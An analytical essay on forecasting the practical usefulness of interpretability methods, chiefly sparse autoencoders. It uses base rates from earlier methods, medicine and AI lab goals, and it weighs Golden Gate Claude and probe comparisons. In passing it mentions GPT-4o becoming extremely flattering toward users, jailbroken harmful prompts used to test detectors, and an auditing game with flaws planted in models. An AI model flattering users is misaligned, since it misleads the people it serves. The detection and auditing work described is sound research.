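Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's prediction. The simplest kind measures how much a slight change in each pixel of an image would change the model's score for the predicted class. Researchers developed many variants with cleaner-looking maps, and mostly judged them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a model had learned. They replaced a trained model's weights with random ones and, in a separate test, trained a model on shuffled labels,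 which it could only memorise. A map that explains the model should change in both cases. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients, hardly did. The Guided BackProp maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values changed, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the input image.

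Those verdicts are open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) found that the results of the random-weights check depended on the images. Guided BackProp also passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Even a pass shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it helps anyone.

The argument over attention took a similar course. Attention weights are numbers inside many language models that set how much the model draws on each word, so people often read them as a measure of importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often didn't correlate with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. In one example, a model answering "Where is Sandra?" attended mostly to the word "garden", but gave almost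 the same output after the researchers moved its attention to an irrelevant word. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that altering the weights for one input at a time proved little. When they trained a whole model to produce misleading weights, those weights stayed closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position, concluding that attention is only a noisy guide to importance.

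Causal tracing is a method for finding where a language model stores a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J put a probability of 0.923 on "Seattle". When researchers added noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time, and the layers that brought "Seattle" back seemed to hold the fact. This reasoning guided two methods for editing facts, ROME and MEMIT, which set a new state of the art. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts and found that tracing gave no useful guidance on where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8%. Edits worked very well in almost every layer tested, whether or not tracing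 had located the fact there.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, saw the same sequence in saliency maps, attention and tools for models that process graphs (networks of linked items). Researchers introduce a method in a simple setting, a broader evaluation raises doubts, and later tests give conflicting evidence about when it works. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes a success, crediting Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus with using a new attribution method in 2013 to find a state-of-the-art image classifier.

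| Method | Outcome | Practical success? |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's method, known as DeconvNet | Led to a state-of-the-art image classifier | Yes |
| Gradient maps | Passed the 2018 checks, but no practical advantage established | No |
| Guided BackProp | Failed in 2018, passed a revised check in 2021 | No |
| GradCAM | Passed the 2018 checks, but no practical advantage established | No |
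| Integrated Gradients | Mixed results in 2018 | No |
| Attention weights | A noisy guide to what matters | No |
| GNNExplainer, for graph models | Tested mainly on patterns planted in artificial data, with reliability elsewhere unsettled | No |
| Causal tracing, as a guide to editing | Almost no help in choosing a layer | No |

### Laplace's rule

One success in eight is 12.5%, but so few cases can't pin the rate down. If none of the eight had succeeded, nobody should have concluded that success was impossible. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession deals with this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After s successes in n cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is

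$$P = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the forecaster starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and treats the cases as independent draws with the same rate. For one success in eight, it gives 2/10, or 20%. On the same assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the underlying rate is between about 4% and 43%, so 20% is only a rough starting estimate.

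Small scoring changes affect the starting figure considerably. If causal tracing gets credit for inspiring ROME and MEMIT, two of the eight methods succeeded and the figure is 30%. A stricter judge could ask for evidence that Zeiler and Fergus needed the new method to find their classifier. That would be reasonable, because Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this method and Guided BackProp partly just recover the input image. If Zeiler and Fergus's success isn't counted, the figure is 10%. Five of the eight methods highlight parts of an image, so they aren't really independent. Counting them as one case leaves four cases, and the rule then gives 33% if that case is a success and 17% if it isn't.

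The 20% applies to one method and one stated practical purpose. A claim that SAEs will win on six of ten tasks is much stronger, so it should start with a lower probability.

Adding SAEs to the list changes the figure for the next method to 2/11, or 18%, if they count as a failure, and to 3/11, or 27%, if they count as a success. A success would move the figure further because it was less expected. SAEs dominated the field's conversation for two years, but they still count as only one case. Anyone whose estimate for the next method falls from 20% to 2% because of SAEs is treating them as dozens of failures.

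Forecasters can learn more from this episode about how forecasts go wrong than about how often methods fail. In 2018, saliency maps looked convincing even when the model had random weights, and eight years later the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues got similarly misleading label scores. A forecaster who has learned from both cases will update less on the next set of attractive results, which can matter far more than changing the base rate by two percentage points.

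### Promising findings in medicine

Medicine offers a larger class of past cases, which researchers selected by a rule. For *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals for articles that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. They found 101 and followed each to October 2002.

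| Definition of success | Number out of 101 | Share | With Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 6% |
| In extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% | 2% |

With 101 cases, Laplace's correction hardly changes the rate, but the definition of success changes it by a factor of 27. The definition also matters when forecasting SAEs. "Someone ran a fair comparison", "SAEs won a fair comparison" and "companies rely on SAEs" are separate claims, so the rate for the first is not a suitable starting probability for the last.

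Most of the promising findings that failed had never been tested in a published randomised trial. Of the 101 findings, 74 had no such trial, and 19 of the other 27 (70%) had at least one favourable result. The 70% overstates how well the findings held up, since people presumably tested the best candidates first and one favourable trial doesn't prove that a treatment works. Still, it suggests adjusting the starting probability for interpretability. A clinical trial is slow and expensive, whereas a team can compare an SAE with a linear probe in weeks, so interpretability methods should be tested more often than medical findings are, and fewer should fail simply because nobody tried them.

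Clinical testing also came about eight times as fast when an author of the original article had an industry affiliation (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, inferred that companies mostly develop ideas they were involved in from the beginning. Much SAE research took place inside companies that build and sell language models, which is a reason to start above medicine's 5% for adoption. Ioannidis also suggested that basic scientists had often made claims too early, with oversimplified assumptions about complex diseases. If that explains most of the failures, faster testing would reveal the failures sooner without improving the findings.

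### Dated goals at AI laboratories

The third class is research goals that AI companies set a date for. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured and acknowledged that success wasn't guaranteed. The plan was to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest, as the team's co-leader discussed on AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In May 2024 the company broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups, Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited sources who said the team had never received the promised share.

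OpenAI has had more success with a nearer goal. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the intern goal. It defined the goal as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose this definition and measured its own results. In its data, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is compatible with working "under human direction", but someone who expects an intern to work alone for an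 afternoon might not count the goal as met.

Anthropic's roadmap adds the two goals whose wording was compared earlier.

| Goal | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core problems of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Open, with the original team gone |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
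| Anthropic: red-teaming that matches outside participants | January 2027 | Met, by Anthropic's comparison |
| Anthropic: interpretability that adds to behavioural tests | October 2026 | Retired without showing the benefit |

If we accept the companies' own claims, two of the three settled goals succeeded, and Laplace's rule gives 3/5, or 60%. If success requires an outside judge, none of the three qualifies and the figure is 20%. Companies tend to give easier goals shorter deadlines, so an early count of settled goals will overstate the success rate. The superalignment goal is still open and may well fail. OpenAI had hoped to solve the whole problem with the help of an automated researcher, but it now expects to have that researcher eight months after its target date for the solution. It also wrote in September that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself.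 Counting this goal as a failure now would lower the 60% to 50%.

This class is better for predicting whether a company will announce that it has met a target than whether a method will beat its rivals. The interpretability class is the closest in subject to a claim about a method's practical usefulness, so 20% is a reasonable starting probability for such a claim. Medicine's 19% for a favourable trial is similar, but success is defined so differently in the two cases that the agreement is mostly luck.

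### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Every method in the list of eight, and the main criticism of each, was public before Bricken and colleagues published their SAE results in October 2023. A forecaster could have drawn up the same list then, but might not have. Someone who knows that SAEs disappointed many researchers will easily remember other disappointments, and the resulting base rate will make the outcome seem to have been foreseeable.

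The sources make this worse. Seven of the eight cases come from papers that examined whether a method or family of methods was reliable, and the one success comes from an essay defending the field. Critics prefer to test famous methods, so the list leaves out hundreds of obscure ones that nobody used or refuted, which would lower the success rate. It also leaves out tools that worked so well that engineers now treat them as ordinary debugging, which would raise it. Ioannidis described a related gap in medicine, where negative results often appear late or not at all.

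The medical study avoids much of this problem by selecting articles by what they promised, not by how they turned out. For interpretability, someone could take every paper at a few major conferences between 2016 and 2018 whose abstract promised a practical use, and have people who don't know the purpose of the exercise score what became of each. Until such a count exists, a forecaster can at least write down the rule for including cases before looking for any, and record which cases were hard to score.

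### Objections to starting from the past

If forecasters can choose any class of past cases, a sceptic can cite medicine's 1%, an enthusiast can cite the laboratories' 60%, and both can claim to have taken the outside view. No formula prevents this, but consistency helps, because a funder who used medicine's 5% against SAEs would also have to use it against the next proposal, even one they liked. Publishing the results from several classes also makes a convenient choice easier to spot. When the classes disagree as widely as these do, the forecaster should treat the starting figure as tentative and revise it readily in response to evidence about the particular method.

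Potts disputes that interpretability has a poor record. Besides Zeiler and Fergus, he credits the field with three more recent gains. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for a rival type of model. Causal abstraction, a way of matching a network's internals to a simpler causal description, improved steering. Work on register tokens, extra inputs that carry no image content, improved image models. Adding all three to the list makes four successes in eleven cases, and Laplace's rule gives 5/13, or 38%. Potts says he could make the list very long, and he is probably right, but a fair success rate would also have to count the findings from the same years that led nowhere.

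Potts concedes more on safety, where he wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering toward its users, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without any known help from interpretability. If only safety uses count, none of the eleven cases succeeds and the figure drops to 1/13, or 8%. This is harsh on methods that never had a safety purpose, but someone forecasting a safety tool should probably start nearer to 8% than to 38%.

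The most serious reason to distrust base rates from past research is that AI now does much of the research work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Interpretability research that took three years at the old pace may soon take one, and a base rate from 2013 to 2023 can't reflect that speedup.

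How much faster research should raise a forecast depends on the claim. Suppose it lets a field try three new methods by a deadline instead of one, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The chance for any particular method stays at 20%, unless the extra work also improves that method. It may, since agents can tune an SAE far more thoroughly than a small team can, but they can tune the competing probe just as thoroughly. Faster research also gets more methods tested, which would remove the most common reason for failure in the medical class.

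Faster research helps least when researchers have chosen the wrong idea or the wrong measure. OpenAI found that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what its agents produced, and it expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than one might infer from its usage figures. Raising the starting probability from 20% to perhaps 25% seems defensible for a named method tested against a strong baseline. For a claim that some interpretability method will pass a given test by 2028, a forecaster could reasonably double the starting probability, and should say how much of the increase comes from faster research so that others can challenge it.

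## How much a striking demonstration should count

A base rate describes methods in general, so a forecaster also needs evidence about the particular method. The best-known early evidence about SAEs came from three demonstrations by Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. The results were real and the researchers described them carefully, but the demonstrations were weaker evidence of practical usefulness than their vividness made them seem.

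### What Anthropic demonstrated

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues examined four latents from their one-layer model. These responded to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The team chose them because a program can check for each one, and said the choice was cherry-picked. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron behaved similarly. A second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, yielded a latent whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the Arabic latent. The team described these case studies as an existence proof.

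Some latents surprised the researchers. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. Hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for the third, which seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported much more abstract latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. One fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers set this latent to a high value on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed to have done so. After they increased a latent for internal conflict, Claude repeated the word and explained that it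 can't forget things on request.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" introduced its simplest examples only to show that interpretable features exist. It also warned against reading too much into the discovery of latents for deception or bioweapons. The dictionary was clearly incomplete, since Claude could list all the London boroughs but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

That same week, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. In the paper's version of the experiment, the researchers held this latent at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, lists some typical replies. Asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed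 to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison asked for pelican names and got "Golden Gate" first. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, he called it all "absurdly fun and weird".

Anthropic warned that Golden Gate Claude was only a research demonstration and might behave in jarring ways. It also called the intervention "a precise, surgical change", which described the change to the activations but hardly the effect, since the bridge came up in most replies. More importantly, it wrote that it had found "millions of concepts" in Claude. Its SAEs had millions of latents, but nobody had checked that millions of them stood for concepts, and most of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead.

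### Four claims that one demonstration can seem to support

Someone who watches Claude turn into a bridge may come away believing several different things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What it means for SAEs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The effect exists | Turning up at least one latent changes the model's replies as the label predicts | One well-checked case |
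| The effect is typical | Most latents have accurate labels and predictable effects | A random sample |
| The explanation is correct | The latent stands for something the model learned and uses | Controls in which that explanation is false |
| The method beats alternatives | An SAE does a stated job better than other methods | A direct comparison on that job |

The three demonstrations showed that the effect exists, and nobody has seriously disputed it. They can't show that it is typical, because the researchers could choose from so many latents. Suppose only one latent in 100,000 could take over a conversation as the bridge latent did. A dictionary of a million latents would contain about ten on average, and the chance of having none would be about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%. A team that searched well would almost certainly find a striking example, however poor the rest of the dictionary was.

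Both teams knew this and also tested random samples. One member of Bricken's team scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He rated 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons, covering both weak and strong activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The team had excluded the 11% of latents that never or almost never fired. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, using a Claude model to write and test the labels, and the latents again did much better. A random sample of 100 can estimate a percentage to within about ten points, however many latents the dictionary has.

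There is good evidence that a typical latent is easier to label than a typical neuron. But an accurate label only predicts when a latent fires, and a latent could fire predictably without reflecting anything the model had learned.

### Good labels from untrained models

One way to test for this is to apply an SAE to a model that has learned nothing. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of their model's weight matrices and trained a new SAE on the result. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, and the team couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone could explain.

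In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on bigger models from the Pythia family of open language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained SAEs on the original and randomised models and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. They had a language model write a label for each latent, then use that label to judge which marked words in a set of passages the latent had really fired on.

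The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. Scores fell to about chance in a control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the small models, which fits the 2023 result for a one-layer model. The label score was therefore less informative for the larger models, the ones people most want to understand.

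The likely explanation is that language is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and even a random network passes on some information about which word it has just read. A latent that fires only on the word "bridge" is therefore easy to label well, whether or not the network has learned anything about bridges. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

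The researchers claimed only that a high average label score doesn't prove that SAEs find something in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing. They cited earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The Golden Gate Bridge latent holds up fairly well against this criticism, because a random network has no way to connect a photograph of the bridge with its Japanese name. The latent fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and even on pictures of it, although the SAE had trained only on text.

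### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the SAE instead. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the latents' directions stayed at random values throughout training. In the second, the encoder's weights stayed random, so which passages activated each latent was largely a matter of chance. In the third and least restricted, the directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. This third version produced the label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

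The other tests gave the following results for one SAE design. The "one concept" test measures whether a single latent can identify, for example, a person's profession or the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5. The "one fact" test measures whether one fact, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
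|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Identifying one concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In their summary, the researchers compare the trained SAE with the best restricted version on each test, which makes the random versions look stronger than any one of them was. Fixing the directions completely made fact editing considerably worse. With three training runs per version, full training was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on fact editing and 21 of 30 on identifying concepts.

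The "near random" limit also leaves more room for learning than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. But when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a useful direction, the SAE still scored 0.64 on identifying concepts and 0.68 on editing facts. Much of a good score on these tests evidently doesn't depend on finding the right directions.

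One possible defence of SAEs is that latents are meaningful in groups, even if single ones aren't. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by allowing five latents per concept. The trained SAE scored 0.85, against 0.80 for the best restricted version. They added that labelling or steering one latent at a time, as in Golden Gate Claude, assumes that each latent means something on its own.

Their artificial data gave a more direct test, because the researchers had chosen the true directions themselves. Three of the four SAE designs recovered at most 9% of the directions in the realistic version. When the researchers made every feature equally common, which should have been easier, one standard design still closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. But TopK's advantage disappeared on Gemma's activations, where its restricted versions again came close to full training.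 The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts. The researchers presented their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Latents that don't come back

If a latent reflects something in the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should usually find it too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on ten language models by changing only the SAE's random starting weights. They ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in the second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

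They traced the problem to a few enormous activations, which cause a single direction to account for nearly all the variance in some models. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of latents, and different training runs learn different combinations. The direction also inflates the reconstruction score. In GPT-2 it holds 97% of the variance, leaving 3% for everything else. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the total misses 0.4%, and if nearly all of that error falls outside the dominant direction, the SAE misses 0.4/3, or about 13%, of the remaining variance. In one larger model, an SAE that scored 99.96% missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

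This problem was largely fixable. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models. The problem had barely affected two Gemma models, in which no direction was so dominant. Across whole dictionaries, though, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred even after the correction. Readers should ask whether an impressive latent appears in a second run, and forecasters should remember that a flaw in current SAEs may be fixed within a year.

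### Whether the benchmarks can settle it

Better benchmarks could replace hand-picked examples, but only if they measure the right thing. Chanin rejects two benchmarks that measure the effects of removing selected latents. He found that scores on them could fall as an SAE trained for longer, so choosing an SAE by these scores could mean choosing one that had barely trained.

Label scores were more repeatable. When he scored the same SAE repeatedly, they varied so little that a difference of about 0.016 between two SAEs would be reliable. The 0.03 gap between trained and partly random dictionaries is therefore probably real, though small. But he couldn't check label scores against a known truth, because his artificial features don't correspond to anything in language, and nobody has shown that the scores track how well an SAE has recovered a model's features.

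Chanin also trained four close variants of one SAE design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, each of the three training runs produced a different winner. The most reliable practical test used probes on 113 datasets, while the standard version uses five. Before changing an estimate at all because a team reports the best benchmark score for its new SAE, a forecaster should ask how many times the team trained each SAE.

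None of these studies asks whether an SAE does a job better than a probe or a well-written prompt, which takes a direct comparison.

### From 20% to 33%

The illustrative claim about SAEs required a win on six of ten safety tasks. A narrower version is that an SAE-based method will beat well-tuned alternatives on one named task by the end of 2025. The record of earlier interpretability methods suggested a starting probability of about 20%, or odds of 0.25, for this version.

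A forecaster in May 2024 would have had to judge how likely Anthropic's demonstrations were if the claim was true, and how likely if it was false. If SAEs were going to win, they would very probably have produced readable latents and some impressive steering by then, so let that probability be 0.9. If they were going to lose, the demonstrations were less likely, since SAEs might have failed on large models or found latents that did nothing when turned up. But a method can clear both hurdles and still lose to a probe, so let the second probability be 0.45. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.45 = 2, and

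$$0.25 \times 2 = 0.5, \qquad \frac{0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 33\%$$

This is a substantial change for evidence that includes only a small comparison with other methods. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues also tried to steer Claude with simple probe directions, made from the same few examples they had used to find each latent. Most of these directions failed, even where steering with the latent had worked. The researchers cautioned that this didn't show probes or steering vectors to be useless in general, and that they didn't yet know whether the advantage mattered in practice. The claim here requires beating well-tuned alternatives, which is much harder than beating these simple probes.

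The six-task version would start lower and end lower. From 5%, a ratio of 2 leads to just under 10%.

The demonstrations felt like stronger evidence than that. Someone who has just watched a chatbot insist that it is a bridge might feel that this was ten times as likely to happen if SAEs were going to be useful as if they weren't. A ratio of ten would raise the odds to 2.5 and the probability to 71%. But no probability can exceed 1, so a ratio of ten requires that a method that won't prove useful would produce demonstrations like these at most 10% of the time. That is hard to believe when researchers can search millions of latents for a good example. Earlier methods had memorable examples too. Causal tracing seemed to find where a model stored the location of the Space Needle, yet it gave almost no help in choosing where to edit.

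If the claim turned out false, the 71% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.51 and the 33% forecast 0.11. If it turned out true, the scores would be 0.08 and 0.44, so the higher forecast is worth making only if the evidence supports it.

The ratio of 2 covers all three demonstrations together. Counting each one separately would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and a probability of 67%, but that would overcount the evidence, because Golden Gate Claude used a latent from the dictionary that Templeton and colleagues had just described. It let thousands of people see a result for themselves but added little evidence. The move from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet added more, because SAEs could easily have failed on the larger model.

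The same demonstrations deserve far more weight for other claims. Someone who doubted in 2023 that SAEs could find steerable latents in a production model should have changed their mind almost completely in May 2024. Someone forecasting whether SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for should have given the base64 latent substantial weight. The practical claim gets a ratio of only 2 because outperforming other methods in a comparison takes much more than finding a latent that works.

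The studies with random controls came too late for a forecaster in May 2024, but anyone judging a new method today can use them. They support giving good label scores a likelihood ratio close to 1, as in the earlier example, where such scores moved a forecast only from 20% to 23%. Steering results and surprising discoveries should count somewhat more, especially if they recur in a second training run.

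### Questions to ask of any demonstration

The answers for Golden Gate Claude show how mixed the record of a single good demonstration can be.

| Question | Golden Gate Claude |
|---|---|
| How many candidates could the researchers choose from? | About 12 million active latents in that dictionary |
| Did they also report a random sample? | Yes for labels, with 100 latents, but that sample didn't test steering |
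| Did they settle on an explanation before testing it? | Yes. The label came from passages that activated the latent, and the steering test used prompts that didn't |
| Would the same procedure give a similar result on a random model or with a random dictionary? | Unlikely for a random model, but unclear for a partly random dictionary |
| Does the result recur when someone trains the SAE again? | Not reported for this latent |
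| What else did the intervention change? | Most replies, including those on unrelated subjects |
| Could a simpler method produce the same behaviour? | A prompt could at least ask for it, and Anthropic stressed only that it hadn't used one |
| How often would a method that later loses produce something this impressive? | Perhaps 45% of the time, on the estimate used here |

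## Checking whether a simpler method does as well

You can get a chatbot to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up a latent or by asking it to. A forecast about practical use depends on which works better. By March 2025, researchers had compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting harmful requests, steering models and removing dangerous knowledge, and the simpler methods had done better in most of the comparisons. Later papers narrowed some of the gaps, but several of them also changed how the methods were compared.

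### What both sides need to share

A fair comparison gives both methods the same data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various methods could tell whether a passage contained a given concept. The team scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A linear probe trained on 144 labelled examples per concept averaged 0.940, while SAE latents chosen by their existing labels averaged 0.695. When the team used the 144 examples to choose the latents, their average rose to 0.917, so most of the gap had come from unequal data. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, did almost as well as these latents, at 0.914.

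The result also depends on how much of the prompt each method can use. Kantamneni and colleagues normally gave every probe the activations at the last token of a prompt, and SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When they let SAE probes use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines the whole prompt, through a probe that learns how much weight to put on each token.

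Unequal tuning is harder to spot. Suppose a team tries ten equally good SAE probes and reports the one with the highest test score. If each score has a random error of about 0.01, the winner will look about 0.015 better than it is, while a baseline run only once gets no such boost. The team can avoid this bias by picking the winner on separate validation data and using the test data only for the final score. Kantamneni and Engels said they were at first excited by apparent SAE wins on noisy datasets, but the wins disappeared when they chose methods by validation score.

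Comparing methods at equal cost is difficult because an SAE is expensive to train but cheap to reuse. Suppose training one and labelling its latents costs $10,000. Wu and colleagues generated labelled examples for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 examples of a concept cost under a cent, and $10,000 would pay for examples of more than a million concepts. The comparison is more favourable to the SAE if someone else has already released a trained one, as Google did for its Gemma models, or if only an expert can label the examples.

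The comparison should include whatever a competent person would try first. For steering, that is usually a prompt; for detection, a linear probe or asking a language model; and for explaining odd behaviour, perhaps a search of the training data. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, worked on an auditing game, in which investigators try to find a flaw that others have planted in a model. He later listed it among the tasks where SAEs had first seemed the best tool, until searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative. The comparison should also include doing nothing, since an intervention that damages a model may be worse than leaving the model alone.

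### Harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a task on which SAEs might have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful even if a jailbreak had got the model to answer it. They reasoned that an ordinary probe can learn accidental patterns in its training data, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should detect the concept itself and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

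They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for a shifted test set with different sources and jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a dangerous request that the model only had to rewrite in capital letters.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent did worse, even after the team trained the SAE further on chat conversations. Probes that used five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well to the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Some of the loss came from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations lost less than 0.002 AUC on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on the shifted set.

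The simpler method scored 0.999, so an SAE had almost no room to do better. The study is therefore strong evidence that an SAE is unnecessary for this task as the team set it up, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs are needed for tasks where linear probes perform poorly.

SAEs did help the team find errors in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Without the SAE, the probe might have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on the shifted set.

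But simpler tools can find such errors too. In a dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues, an SAE latent that seemed to respond to punctuation was good at separating passages written by people from those written by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT passages tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The team then ran its ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that the probe also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the team could have reached the same conclusion without an SAE. Subhash and Josh still found the SAE considerably easier to use, because websites for browsing latents already existed, and suggested that SAEs might do better in a test with a time limit.

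### 113 datasets

A single task may happen to suit one method, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification datasets. The tasks included determining whether a sentence was grammatical and whether a headline had run on the front page. The team imagined a practitioner who has five standard methods, picks whichever does best on validation data and records its test score. The practitioner then adds SAE probes to the options and repeats the process. Any rise in the test score is the benefit of having SAEs available.

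SAE probes gave no benefit when data was plentiful and balanced. The practitioner would have picked one on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The team had expected this because an SAE discards some information. It thought SAEs would help when a good probe was harder to train, so it tried four such regimes.

| Regime | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
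|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding them |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding them |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Translated or altered prompts, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

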